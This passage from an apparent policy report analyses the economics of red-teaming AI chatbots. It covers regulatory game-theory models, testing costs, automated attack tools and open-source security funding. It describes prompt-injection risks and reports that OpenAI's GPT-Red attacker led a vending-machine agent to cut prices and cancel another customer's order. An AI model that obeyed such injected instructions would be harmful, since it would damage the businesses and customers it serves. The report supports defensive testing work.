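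At the $10,000 per test assumed earlier, the 200 tests would cost $2 million, plus the cost of repeating the attacks. Existing programs could supply some of the data more cheaply, but the organizers of Singapore's pilot, for example, never saw the test results. A new study should require testers to report each flaw's layer, likely harm and repair, even if it keeps the deployers' names secret. Owners who agree to take part may be more careful than those who refuse, so the study would probably still undercount local flaws.

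## Does a duty on one layer make the other do less?

A government that knew which layer held most of the harmful flaws could require the companies in that layer to test. But companies in other layers might respond by testing less. A model provider might cut back if its customers had to test more, and a travel agency might skip its own checks if the provider had to do them. The duty could then shift testing from one company to another without making any chatbot safer.

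Two recent papers analyze this problem with game theory, assuming that each company does whatever earns it the most while anticipating what the others will do. In one paper, a weak duty on the firms that use a model can make the final product less safe, while in the other it never does. Neither paper uses data from real AI companies, so their conclusions depend on how well their assumptions fit those companies.

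### A provider and one specialist

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a provider of a general AI system and a "specialist" that adapts it to one field, as a plugin vendor or a travel agency might. Both companies invest in performance and safety in the full model, but a simpler version in which they invest only in safety is enough to show the problem.

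The provider moves first and brings the system to safety level β₀. The specialist then raises it to the final level, β₁. Customers pay more for a safer product, so revenue is r for each unit of final safety. The provider receives a share δ of the revenue and the specialist keeps the rest. Each company's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds, multiplied by c₀ for the provider and c₁ for the specialist. Their profits are:

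Provider: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

Specialist: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Suppose r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the companies split the revenue equally. Each additional unit of safety then brings the specialist 0.5 in revenue. Its marginal cost is twice the amount of safety it has already added, so it stops at 0.25, whatever level of safety it receives. The provider faces the same trade-off and also adds 0.25. Final safety is 0.5, and each company earns 0.1875 after costs.

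### How a weak floor lowers safety

Suppose a law requires the specialist's finished product to have a safety level of at least 0.49. This seems harmless because the product already reaches 0.5.

But the provider now knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 to sell anything. If the provider invests nothing, the specialist has to supply all 0.49, at a cost of about 0.240. Its share of the revenue is 0.245, so it makes a tiny profit and stays in business. The provider also receives 0.245 and has no costs, so it earns more than the 0.1875 it earned before. Safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

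Before the law, any cut in the provider's safety work would have made the final product less safe and reduced the provider's revenue. With the safety floor in place, the specialist has to make up for the cut.

The fall can be larger. In this example, the provider does better by investing nothing once the floor is above 0.375, so a floor just above that level would lower safety by about a quarter. A floor below 0.375 changes nothing, and one above 0.5 raises safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that, for any revenue split that gives both companies a share, some weak floor on the specialist lowers safety. The range of harmful floors is wider when the provider's share is larger.

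Letting the companies renegotiate doesn't solve the problem. If the law sets the floor at 0.49 and the companies then choose the split that maximizes their combined profit, the provider's share rises to almost 88 percent. Each company contributes 0.245, the specialist earns nothing, and safety is still 0.49.

### A floor on the provider, or on both

If the law instead requires the provider to reach 0.3, the specialist still adds 0.25, and final safety rises to 0.55. Requiring less than 0.25 from the provider has no effect. Neither requirement can lower safety, because no rule forces the specialist to fill a gap that the provider leaves.

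| Minimum safety required | Provider reaches | Final safety | Provider's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Provider 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.185 | 0.213 |
| Specialist 1 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Provider 0.5, specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With the two floors in the last row, safety doubles and both companies earn more than they did without any law. A private agreement to do the same would not last. Once the provider had reached 0.5, the specialist could add only its usual 0.25 and earn 0.3125, rather than the 0.25 it would earn by keeping its promise. That would leave the provider with 0.125, so it wouldn't go as high as 0.5. Laufer and colleagues call regulation a "commitment device" because it lets each company rely on the other. They suggest this may help explain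 why some companies ask for regulation.

A floor of 1 on the specialist alone produces the same safety, but the provider then does much less of the work and takes all the profit. The case for adding a duty on the provider is therefore partly about who pays.

Floors on both the provider and the specialist can also backfire if the provider's floor is too low. With floors of 0.1 for the provider and 0.45 for the specialist, the provider cuts its contribution to 0.1 and final safety is 0.45. To prevent this, the law has to require the provider to do at least as much as it would have done without the floors.

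### Twenty travel agencies and one provider

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies one provider that serves several competing firms. Tsoy's example is travel agencies whose chatbots might give unqualified legal advice about canceling a booking.

The provider first decides how much to invest in safety. It then bargains with each firm over a fee, each firm decides how much safety work to add, and the firms compete for customers. Accidents cost the firms money, through fines or lost reputation, but cost the provider nothing directly. The provider invests because firms will pay more for a safer model.

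Investment here means collecting examples for safety training, which could come from red-teaming. The provider's work, n, helps every firm, while a firm's own work, k, helps only that firm but suits its business better. A firm's safety level is

s = k + n^ρ

The transfer exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's work carries over to the firms. If ρ is 0.5, 25 units of the provider's work are worth 5 units of a firm's own. The model starts with one unit of safety for free, so the provider pays for n − 1 units.

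Each sale costs a firm

a + b / s^β

Here a is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model, b is the size of the accident costs that safety work can reduce, and β is how quickly they fall. Let A be the amount by which a firm's profit falls when its cost per sale rises by one, and λ the price of one unit of the firm's own safety work. The firm keeps adding safety until the next unit would save it only as much as it costs:

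βbA / s^(1+β) = λ

The firm's target is the value of s that solves this equation. The firm adds whatever the provider's contribution leaves short of the target, or nothing if the provider has already reached it. The firm therefore does less when the provider does more, unlike the specialist in the other model, which always adds the same amount.

Now suppose there are 20 firms (m = 20), each with a target of 12. Another unit of the provider's work saves each firm λρn^(ρ−1). If the firms pay flat fees, the provider captures a fraction φ of those savings, where φ is its bargaining power. It stops investing when

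φmλρn^(ρ−1) = λₚ

where λₚ is the price of one unit of the provider's work. With ρ and φ both 0.5 and each unit of work costing 1, the left side is 5 divided by the square root of n, so the provider stops at 25. If it counted all the firms' savings, the left side would be twice as large, and the provider would stop at 100.

| | What the provider chooses | What would be cheapest overall |
|---|---|---|
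| Provider's investment | 25 | 100 |
| What this is worth to each firm | 5 | 10 |
| Each firm adds | 7 | 2 |
| Safety at each firm | 12 | 12 |
| Provider's cost | 24 | 99 |
| Cost to all 20 firms | 140 | 40 |
| Total cost | 164 | 139 |

Travelers get the same safety either way, but it costs 25 more when the provider does too little. So who pays can affect the cost of safety without affecting its level.

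### Why the provider stops at 25

The provider bargains over fees after it has invested, when it can't take the money back, so a firm can insist on keeping half the benefit. Economists call this a hold-up problem. When the provider has invested 25, another unit would cost it 1 and save the firms a total of 2. The provider would receive only 1 of those savings, so it has no reason to invest more.

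Raising the investment to 100 would cost the provider another 75 and save the firms 100. Fees would rise by 50, leaving the provider 25 worse off and the firms 50 better off. If each firm paid the provider an extra 2 in advance, everyone would gain. But any single firm could refuse and still use the safer model, as with the pooled fund in the earlier example.

A flat fee doesn't affect how much a firm sells, but a charge per use makes each sale more expensive and helps the firm's rivals. A dollar paid per use therefore costs the firm more than a dollar, or about $1.28 if customers see the agencies as fairly similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1). The firm then agrees to pay less, the provider invests only about 15, and the total cost rises to 176. This is probably the more realistic case, because model providers commonly charge for use.

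### Competing on safety

The firms have the opposite problem, because competition generally makes them spend more on safety than is best for the industry as a whole. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more trips, partly by taking customers from other agencies. It counts these customers as a gain, although the other agencies lose them.

With similarity still at 0.5, and β equal to 1, the target that maximizes the industry's combined profits is about 4.4 instead of 12. Counting the benefit of lower prices to travelers raises it to about 11. So most of the extra spending hurts the agencies but not their customers. Neither figure includes the harm that accidents do to customers. Tsoy adds that harm in an appendix, where it usually justifies more safety. It can justify less if most accidents are unavoidable, because lower costs lead to more sales and therefore more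 accidents.

This result is encouraging, but it holds only if firms are harmed when their chatbots fail, and a leaked passport number mostly harms the traveler.

### Duties, fines and subsidies in Tsoy's model

Requiring the 20 firms to reach a safety level of 10 changes nothing, since they already reach 12. If the law requires 15, each firm adds 10 units instead of 7, while the provider still invests 25. Tsoy proves that the provider never invests less in response to such a requirement, so setting it too low cannot reduce safety.

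A duty on the provider, by contrast, does make the firms do less. If the provider has to invest 100, each firm cuts its work from 7 units to 2. Safety stays at 12, but the total cost falls from 164 to 139. Safety would rise only if the provider had to invest more than 144, and by then the firms would have stopped adding anything. A very strict duty could make the provider leave the market or make the firms stop using the model.

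Fines for accidents increase b. If β is 1, fines that raise b by 56 percent raise the firms' target from 12 to 15. They then have the same effect on everyone's safety work as the duty to reach 15. The provider doesn't change its investment, because the amount it saves the firms depends on the price of the work it replaces, and the fines don't change that price.

Subsidies have less obvious effects:

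- **For the provider.** If taxpayers pay half the cost of the provider's safety work, it invests 100. This costs taxpayers about 50 and makes the whole arrangement cheaper, but safety stays at 12.
- **For the firms.** If taxpayers pay half the firms' costs instead, safety rises to about 17 when β is 1. But the provider cuts its investment from 25 to about 6, because its work now saves the firms only half as much money. Taxpayers pay about 145.

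Vouchers for small deployers could therefore make a provider do less, even in the model where a duty on those deployers doesn't.

Tsoy also considers making the provider liable for accidents. If the law moves part of the firms' existing liability to the provider, the provider raises its fees to match, and neither safety nor anyone's profit changes. This result assumes that the provider and each firm can bargain over both the fee and the firm's safety work. A travel agency that spends $40 a month on a standard contract can't bargain over either.

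### Why the models disagree

Tsoy attributes the backfire to the other paper's simple cost formula and its lack of a direct model of competition and bargaining. The lack of bargaining alone can't explain it, because Laufer and colleagues found that safety still fell when the companies could renegotiate their shares. What the companies are dividing seems to matter more.

In the model by Laufer and colleagues, the provider receives a share of revenue, so it loses nothing when the specialist has to spend more on safety. In Tsoy's, the fee depends on how much the AI model is worth to a firm after the firm has paid for its own safety work, so firms will agree to pay the provider less if it leaves more of that work to them.

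The backfire in the numerical example would disappear if the provider received half of the specialist's profit instead of half its revenue. The specialist would then bear only half the cost of its own safety work, so it would add 0.5 instead of 0.25, and final safety would be 0.75. The provider would have no reason to cut its investment in response to any floor below that level.

Even when no law applies, Tsoy's firms make up for missing safety until they reach their target, so a weak floor gives the provider no new guarantee. The specialist in the other model fills the gap only because the law requires it.

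The six-person agency doesn't fit either model well. It probably does no adversarial testing, and it pays a posted price instead of negotiating. That price resembles a share of revenue, because the provider earns the same from each message however much the agency spends on safety. This makes backfiring somewhat more plausible than Tsoy's result suggests.

However, a large provider also serves florists, banks and hospitals, and it would be unlikely to cut its testing for all of them just because a new law applied to travel agencies. A weak duty on every deployer at once would be riskier. To cut back, the provider would also have to trust that thousands of small firms could replace its work, and they clearly could not retrain its model. The risk therefore seems modest, and a legal minimum for the provider's testing, set close to what it already does, would reduce it further.

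### When one layer's work helps the other

Both models treat the provider's safety work as a substitute for the firms' own. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) studies a case in which the provider's work and the firms' work complement each other. Its model is about product quality rather than safety, but the contrast with the first two models is useful.

A provider sells fine-tuning to two competing firms. The quality of a firm's product is α + V, where α is the quality of the original model and V is the amount of the firm's own data used to train it further. The provider pays for the computing and the firm pays to prepare the data. If the government subsidizes the computing, the provider charges less for fine-tuning and the firms buy more of it. In Tsoy's model, by contrast, helping the provider makes the firms do less.

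Such subsidies always benefit consumers, but the benefit exceeds the public cost only when computing and data preparation are fairly cheap and the subsidy isn't too large. Qian and colleagues also find that stronger competition on quality always helps consumers, while stronger price competition can hurt them when these costs are low, because firms spend less on quality. If safety works the same way as quality, a public rating that lets travelers compare chatbots could be more useful than pressure to lower prices.

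Red-teaming by a provider can both replace and support testing by others. A travel agency has less to test if the provider has trained its model to ignore hidden instructions. When the provider publishes the mock travel agency it uses for testing, the plugin vendor can test more for the same money. Deployers are therefore less likely to cut back on their own testing if the provider has to share its testing tools than if it only has to test.

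### What the models leave out

Both papers assume that a regulator can measure safety and enforce the rules perfectly. No regulator could tell a chatbot with a safety level of 0.49 from one at 0.50, and few could inspect thousands of small firms. Weak enforcement would make a duty on deployers less effective but also less likely to backfire, because a provider that expected deployers to ignore the law couldn't count on them to replace its own safety work.

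Tsoy's main results also assume identical firms, and the 20-firm example assumes that a unit of safety work costs a travel agency as much as it costs the provider. An agency with no technical staff would surely pay more, so leaving the work to the firms would be more wasteful. Laufer and colleagues mostly analyze a single specialist and leave competition between specialists for later research.

Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic harm. It covers everyday errors that become gradually rarer with more training data, so it is of little use in deciding if a provider should test whether its AI would help users with biological weapons.

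Testing is only one kind of safety spending, and its benefits don't grow as smoothly as they do in these formulas. Red-teaming may find nothing for a hundred hours and then, in the next hour, reveal a flaw in every chatbot that uses the model.

### Evidence from other industries

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* draws on Shavell's work to argue that leaving one party without exposure encourages it to invest too little. Bank cards are a well-known example. In 2006, Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore compared disputes over card fraud in the United States and Britain. American banks generally had to refund a customer unless they could show that the customer was cheating. British banks could reject complaints much more easily, yet they spent more on security and suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore attributed this to staff becoming careless because they knew nobody would take the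 complaints seriously.

American card networks later gave two layers a reason to act at the same time. From October 2015, the cost of counterfeit-card fraud in shops generally fell on whichever side had not adopted chip cards, the merchant or the bank that issued the card. Neither side could save money by leaving the upgrade to the other. Visa reported that such fraud had since dropped by about three-quarters at merchants that had upgraded. The chips themselves caused most of that drop, and criminals moved some of their fraud online.

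British supermarkets show that a duty on the company closest to the customer can also make its suppliers do more. The Food Safety Act 1990 allowed a seller to defend itself by proving that it had taken all reasonable precautions. Supermarkets responded by inspecting their suppliers more closely, and in 1998 their trade association published a common standard for these inspections. The opposite happens to the specialist in the model by Laufer and colleagues. But a supermarket can threaten to stop buying from a small food producer, whereas a travel agency has no such power over a model provider. A large website platform might have that power over a plugin vendor.

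## Can small deployers afford testing as it gets cheaper?

The dispute over who should pay matters less if testing costs almost nothing. If an AI agent could attack the travel agency's chatbot for a few dollars and report what it found, the agency could buy the test itself, and nobody would need to design levies or vouchers. Sellers of automated tests encourage this view. Amazon's cloud business released an automated penetration-testing service in March 2026 and promised round-the-clock testing "at a fraction of the cost" of manual tests (AWS, 2026).

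It is largely true that the attacks themselves are getting cheaper, but they are only part of the cost of testing. Before the attacks, somebody has to build a copy of the chatbot that can't touch real bookings and write down what the chatbot must never do. Afterwards, somebody has to judge which attacks really worked and fix the flaws. The agency should test again every time the provider updates the model.

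Judging a model's answers can cost more than attacking it, even when both are automated. In *AutoRISE* (2026), an AI agent developed attacks on language models in about 15 hours for $116. Judging accounted for 54 to 72 percent of that cost because three AI judges scored every answer. Trying the finished attacks on another model cost only $1 to $3.

Retesting also takes more work than a single run, because one failed attack after a repair is weak evidence that the repair worked. Forrester's *How To Build AI Red Teams That Actually Work* notes that a prompt can succeed one day and fail the next, so testers should run it many times and report how often it succeeds.

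### Prices in 2025 and 2026

The available prices for human-led tests are mostly sellers' own estimates. Synack's *How Much Does a Pentest Cost?* puts an ordinary penetration test at $5,000 or more, with an average of $18,300. TrustedSec estimates $40,000 to $80,000 for a broader red-team assessment of a company with 100 to 1,000 employees. For AI systems, Aona estimates AU$15,000 to AU$80,000 for two to four weeks' work. The bottom of that range is roughly US$10,000, the price assumed earlier for testing the travel agency's chatbot.

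Automated tests have firmer prices. AWS charges $50 per task-hour and bills each task separately, even when several run at once. Its price list gives examples of $173 for a new API, $1,200 for an online shop and $1,563 for a complex business service. Customers can recheck each flaw three times for free, and since August AWS (2026) has let them cap the hours a test may use. But none of the examples is a chatbot. A service designed for web applications might detect that the agency's booking page shows one customer another's trip, but never try to persuade the chatbot to cancel that trip.

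Netguru's *AI Security Testing Costs Overview* describes a closer case, in which the software consultancy tested its own AI sales agent with Promptfoo, a free tool that writes hostile messages, sends them and grades the answers. Each message ran the whole agent, including its connections to other services, and Netguru put the cost at about 5 cents a message. A standard list covering OWASP's top ten risks for language-model applications took 12,600 messages, or about $630, while a shortened version took 2,550 messages and cost $127. The largest list cost $1,239. These estimates cover only model use, not staff time.

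### Free tools and their owners

Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026*, updated in November, lists ten free open-source tools. Nvidia maintains garak, which scans a model for jailbreaks and leaks. Microsoft maintains PyRIT, which security teams use to script long conversations, and the Chinese company Tencent has a tool for attacking agents. Inspect comes from Britain's AI Security Institute. Smaller projects get less attention. The best fit for a single small chatbot is promptmap, which scans a custom application for prompt injection, but nobody had changed its code since December 2025.

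OpenAI now owns Promptfoo, which has the most followers of the ten. OpenAI (2026) announced the purchase in March and said it would keep building the free version, and Promptfoo promised to keep supporting other companies' models. According to Promptfoo's price page, the free version allows 10,000 test messages a month. That would cover Netguru's short list but not its full top-ten list. The allowance also includes the AI model that some tests need to write the attacks and grade the answers. OpenAI is therefore subsidizing a little of the testing that small deployers do.

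OpenAI could also lower the limit. It also has a conflict of interest when its tool tests a rival's model. The license lets anyone copy the code and continue the project without OpenAI, though they would have to pay for the AI models themselves. OpenAI may buy more such expertise. It was in early talks to acquire Trail of Bits, which finds and fixes flaws in open-source software, according to The Information's *OpenAI Eyes Acquisition That Could Boost Cybersecurity Business*.

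Paid services mostly aim at larger customers. Of the six commercial platforms that Agent Security Index compares, only Enkrypt AI publishes prices. It has a free plan with basic red-team tests, and its cheapest paid plan costs $149 a month, nearly four times what the travel agency spends on the model. OpenAI offers a managed service to enterprise customers. OpenAI's *Red teaming* tells them to submit only what they own or have permission to test, and to get OpenAI's written consent before using the service to look for flaws in third-party code. The travel agency's plugin would count as third-party code.

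### Flaws found per dollar

The most useful comparison of people and machines comes from ordinary computer security. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, set ten professionals and several AI agents loose on a university network of about 8,000 machines. They paid each professional a flat $2,000. Their own system, ARTEMIS, ran in two versions, one using GPT-5 and the other a mixture of models. Dividing cost by valid findings gives these results:

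| Tester | Cost | Valid findings | Cost per valid finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional, on average | $2,000 | 6.9 | $290 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | $291 | 6 | $49 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | $944 | 9 | $105 |

The comparison slightly overstates what the machines' findings cost, because the costs cover 16 hours and the findings only the first ten. More importantly, it leaves out human labor on the mach side. The machine costs include only what the researchers paid for the models, although a team member watched the agents the whole time and could stop them. Someone also had to check the reports, and nearly half of what the GPT-5 version reported was wrong. It once reported that it had logged in with a default password when the server had only sent it back to the login page.

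A count of findings also doesn't show what the agents missed. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take control of a Windows machine through a web page with buttons and menus. ARTEMIS, which worked by typing commands, reported only minor flaws in the same page. But typing commands helped with an old server whose page wouldn't load in a modern browser. The professionals gave up on it, while both versions of ARTEMIS broke in. Those agents ran on 2025 models, and newer ones are probably better at using web pages.

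Other studies report even lower prices in easier settings. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026) reports $2.68 to $3.63 per confirmed flaw, but in a practice network deliberately filled with flaws. For language models, *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports about $12.50 per flaw and 3.9 hours of expert work saved, which would cost $585 at $150 an hour.

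*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) analyzed 214,271 attempts at 30 challenges on a practice site. Automated attempts succeeded 69.5 percent of the time and manual ones 47.6 percent. But only about 5 percent of users automated anything, and they may well have been the most skilled. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) warns against such comparisons for this reason, and because automated attempts cost so much less than human ones that the success rate per attempt means little.

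OpenAI's best automated attacker is not for sale. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes how this model learned to attack by practicing against other models, which learned to resist it. In OpenAI's tests, the attacker succeeded in 84 percent of scenarios, compared with 13 percent for human testers, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI створила ШІ-хакера для пошуку вразливостей* (2026). When it attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine, it cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and canceled another customer's order, exposing a flaw very similar to the one in the travel agency's chatbot.

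*OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI keeps GPT-Red in-house because it works too well to release. Deployers benefit when OpenAI uses GPT-Red's attacks to train safer models, but they can't use it to test their own booking systems.

### What cheaper AI does to the bill

The cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year, according to Roodman and Bye (2026) in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of work by the research group Epoch AI. They looked for the cheapest model that could reach each score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. Scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025, and less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents. The price of a new level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first and about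 fivefold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye caution that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice.

Falling model prices make it cheaper to run attacks, have a model grade the answers, and repeat both after an update. They don't directly lower the hourly cost of building a test copy of the booking system or repairing it.

Falling prices may not make attacks cheaper for a tester who always wants the strongest attacker. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that a given level of performance gets 5 to 10 times cheaper each year, while running the most advanced models gets 3 to 18 times more expensive. A tester could save money by using last year's model, but criminals may be using a newer one.

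### One agency's yearly bill

Suppose the travel agency tests its chatbot thoroughly once a year and more briefly after each of four model updates, using outside help at $150 an hour. In the human-led version, the tester spends 12 hours setting up, 36 attacking the chatbot and 18 judging the results. Fixing the flaws takes 10 hours, and each of the shorter tests also takes 10.

The hours in this example are invented. In the automated version, setup takes eight hours because somebody still has to build the test copy and describe the agency's rules. A full run, including a first round of grading by AI, costs $630, as it did at Netguru. A person then spends six hours checking what the tool flagged. Fixing the problems still takes 10 hours. Each later test uses the $127 short list and needs two hours of checking. The last column keeps the same hours and makes the AI 13 times cheaper.

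| Part of the bill | Human-led | Automated | Automated, with AI 13 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up | $1,800 | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| Running attacks | $5,400 | $630 | $48 |
| Judging results | $2,700 | $900 | $900 |
| Fixing flaws | $1,500 | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Four later tests | $6,000 | $1,708 | $1,239 |
| **Total** | **$17,400** | **$5,938** | **$4,887** |

Automation cuts the cost of testing by about two-thirds, to $5,938. The 13-fold fall in the price of AI then reduces that by only another 18 percent, because $4,800 of it pays for people's time.

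In the earlier example, testing saved the agency $1,500 a year and its customers $12,000. If all three versions of the test protect them equally well, the human-led one costs more than the $13,500 it saves, including repairs and later tests. The automated one costs much less than it saves. But the agency would decline it even if the AI were free, because it receives only $1,500 of the benefit. Automation therefore makes the market failure worse in this case, because the agency now turns down a test whose total benefit exceeds its cost.

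The price of AI matters more once someone else has eliminated most of the human work. Suppose the plugin vendor spends $30,000 on a ready-made test for its 3,000 customers, or $10 each, and the agency needs only four hours a year to confirm the findings and change its settings. At today's AI prices, the agency would pay $1,748, slightly more than the testing saves it. If AI prices fell 13-fold, it would pay $698 and should buy the testing. Deployers might then pay for their own tests, but only because the vendor had built the test first.

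### Attackers pay less too

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that tools that help defenders find flaws cheaply also help criminals. Suppose a criminal can expect to make $40 from the data behind an average small firm's chatbot. Small firms are fairly safe if an attack takes $200 worth of effort, but all of them are worth attacking if it takes $15. Cheap automation could therefore raise the agency's expected losses above $1,500, which would give it a better reason to test but leave it worse off.

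The agency has some advantages over a criminal, since it can test the chatbot before it goes live and knows the chatbot's instructions and permissions. But it has to pay someone to check every alarm the tests raise and then fix every real flaw, while a criminal knows an attack has worked when it produces passport numbers.

### Rules that only the owner knows

Human experts were necessary at every stage of Singapore's pilot, and a cheaper tool doesn't provide their knowledge. For example, someone at a travel agency has to decide whether a wife may cancel her husband's trip, or whether a travel companion may see the hotel address, before a tool can check the chatbot's answers.

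An AI agent could read the chatbot's instructions, draft 20 such questions for the owner and turn the answers into tests. That could cut setup from eight hours to one or two. It would work less well for dangers the owner has never thought about, such as the violent ex-husband asking about the flight to Lisbon, though a good agent might well suggest some of those too.

### Findings that the agency can't use

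The agency might learn from a scan that its plugin accepts forged messages, a flaw only the vendor can repair. If thousands of deployers run the same free scan, the vendor gets thousands of copies of the same report, a burden that volunteer maintainers of open-source software already face.

Companies also sell automated repair, but mostly for firms that have code to repair. AWS charges a monthly fee based on the size of the customer's code, plus a charge for the work on each flaw. Its example for a small codebase comes to $1,200 a month. A plugin vendor could use this service. Promptfoo's price page lists guided repair as an enterprise feature, although the smallest firms probably need the guidance most.

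The agency can fairly easily fix flaws in its own permissions once it knows about them. A cheap scan and a plainly written report might be all it needs for these flaws.

### When the scan finds nothing

An owner who sees a clean report may feel safe enough to connect the passport scans. The report's reliability depends partly on the number of attempts. Netguru's full top-ten list works out at 420 messages for each type of test, and the short list at 85. If each message has an independent 1 percent chance of exposing a certain flaw, the full list misses it 1.5 percent of the time and the short list 43 percent. Cheaper AI helps because, after a 13-fold fall in price, the full list would cost about $48, and the agency would have little reason to use the short one.

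Sending more test messages from a general list doesn't help if none of them requests another traveler's passport number. Netguru warns that its standard lists are only the tool's recommended minimum and that nobody has independently validated them. It also found that results can vary between runs, because one AI model writes the attacks and another grades the answers. As with a provider's tests, the report should state what the scan covered, so the owner can see when it left out passports.

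## What the funding of open-source security shows

Even a perfect scan of the travel agency's chatbot would miss flaws in the software underneath it. If the agency's website uses WordPress, it also depends on PHP, the programming language WordPress is written in. PHP is open source, so anyone can read, use and change its code for free. The agency has almost certainly never paid for it, and neither have most other firms that rely on it.

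Open source is the closest record of whether firms that share a component will pay to secure it. Four times since 2014, free software has suddenly endangered companies that could easily have afforded to maintain it.

### Heartbleed and $2,000 a year

In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that let attackers read pieces of a server's memory. A large share of websites used OpenSSL to encrypt passwords and card numbers. The project had been getting about $2,000 a year in donations, according to the Linux Foundation's *Newly formed Core Infrastructure Initiative is the industry’s collective response*. The rest of its money came from support contracts. Its annual income had never passed $1 million, and it had one full-time worker, as Krawczyk reported at the time.

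Donations rose to about $9,000 in the week of the disclosure, which SDxCentral (2014) described as money pouring in. Larger sums came through the Core Infrastructure Initiative, which the nonprofit Linux Foundation launched on April 24. Digital Trends reported that 13 companies, including Amazon, Facebook, Google and Microsoft, each pledged $100,000 a year for three years, a total of $3.9 million. Internet News' *Linux Foundation Core Infrastructure Initiative Funding Hits $5.4 Million* (2014) reported that the total was $5.4 million by the end of May.

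A year later, the initiative was paying two of OpenSSL's main developers and had arranged the team's first meeting in 15 years, according to the Linux Foundation's *Answering the Call for Werner Kochs Everywhere*. But each company probably pledged less than it spent on one senior engineer, and the pledges had an end date. In 2020 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), another Linux Foundation body, replaced the initiative.

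### Log4Shell and a $150 million plan

Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, became public in December 2021. Log4j is a free tool that Java programs use to record what they do. An attacker could take over a server by getting it to record a certain line of text, for example by typing it into a search box. The flaw resembled prompt injection because the software treated text as an instruction when it should only have stored it.

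Volunteers maintained Log4j under the nonprofit Apache Software Foundation. Ralph Goers, one of the main maintainers, had a full-time job elsewhere and three sponsors on the code-hosting site GitHub. In May 2022 the Linux Foundation and OpenSSF presented a two-year plan, costing about $150 million, to improve open-source security. Six companies pledged an initial $30 million. Google and Microsoft had already started a fund called Alpha-Omega with $5 million. Later in 2022 Germany's government created what is now the Sovereign Tech Agency, which has since paid for work on Log4j.

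Some of this money lasted. Alpha-Omega has made more than 70 grants worth over $20 million (Linux Foundation, 2026). That is far less than $150 million, though other bodies also funded work on the problem. Hosting an important project does not guarantee a foundation much income. The Apache Software Foundation, which hosts Log4j and hundreds of other projects, took in only about $2.4 million in 2024. The Linux Foundation took in $292 million (Zorz, 2026, *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*).

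### The XZ backdoor

In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logging in to a test machine took about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool found in most versions of Linux. Somebody using the name Jia Tan had planted it after spending more than two years doing useful work for the project and winning the trust of its maintainer, Lasse Collin, who decided what went into the official version. Collin had described XZ as an unpaid hobby project. Freund caught the backdoor before it reached most of the Linux versions that companies rely on.

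A security test might not have helped XZ much, because the report would have gone to the attacker. The project needed a second trustworthy maintainer with paid time to check the work. The attack led to many warnings but no rescue fund on the scale of the one after Heartbleed. GitHub started a wider fund that November, with $10,000 and security training for each of 125 projects.

A neglected open-source chatbot plugin would be vulnerable to the same trick. Its tired owner might hand it over to a helpful stranger, and thousands of websites would then install whatever the stranger added.

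### PHP2Shell

The PHP emergency of October 2026 is an especially useful case for anyone designing a testing fund, because the repair took two years even though someone had paid for a test. In 2024 the Sovereign Tech Agency funded PHP's first outside security audit in years. According to PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer fixing one of the problems from the audit saw signs of another, in how PHP behaves when it runs out of memory. Nobody could show how an attacker would exploit it, and other flaws seemed more urgent.

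PHP's security team drafted several repairs, but each had a drawback, such as breaking existing programs or requiring changes to many third-party extensions. The team decided by consensus and feared making the wrong choice, so the work stopped and restarted for months. The foundation calls this "a structural failure" and blames both the team's decision process and its lack of resources.

On July 30, 2026, the security firm Calif began another audit, which OpenAI paid for, according to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026). Twelve days later, a Calif researcher reported that the old problem would let an attacker take over a server. OpenAI reported the same cause that day, and Google's security company Wiz reported it later. PHP released its repairs on October 21, 71 days after Calif's report. News of the flaws had leaked the day before, and European and British agencies advised organizations to take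 affected systems offline. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that the world largely avoided a wave of mass hacking.

PHP may run as many as 70 percent of websites. The PHP Foundation, which supports it, had one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors, according to its director (*PHP Foundation ‘under-funded’ with one full-time staff member, director says*, Reuters in The Kathmandu Post, 2026). Its ten largest organizational donors had given about $2.05 million over almost five years, according to the donor list on Open Collective's *PHP Foundation*. About 60 percent of that came from Automattic, which runs WordPress.com, and JetBrains, which sells tools to programmers. The parties that gain most pay and nearly everyone else free-rides, which is close to what Varian's model predicts.

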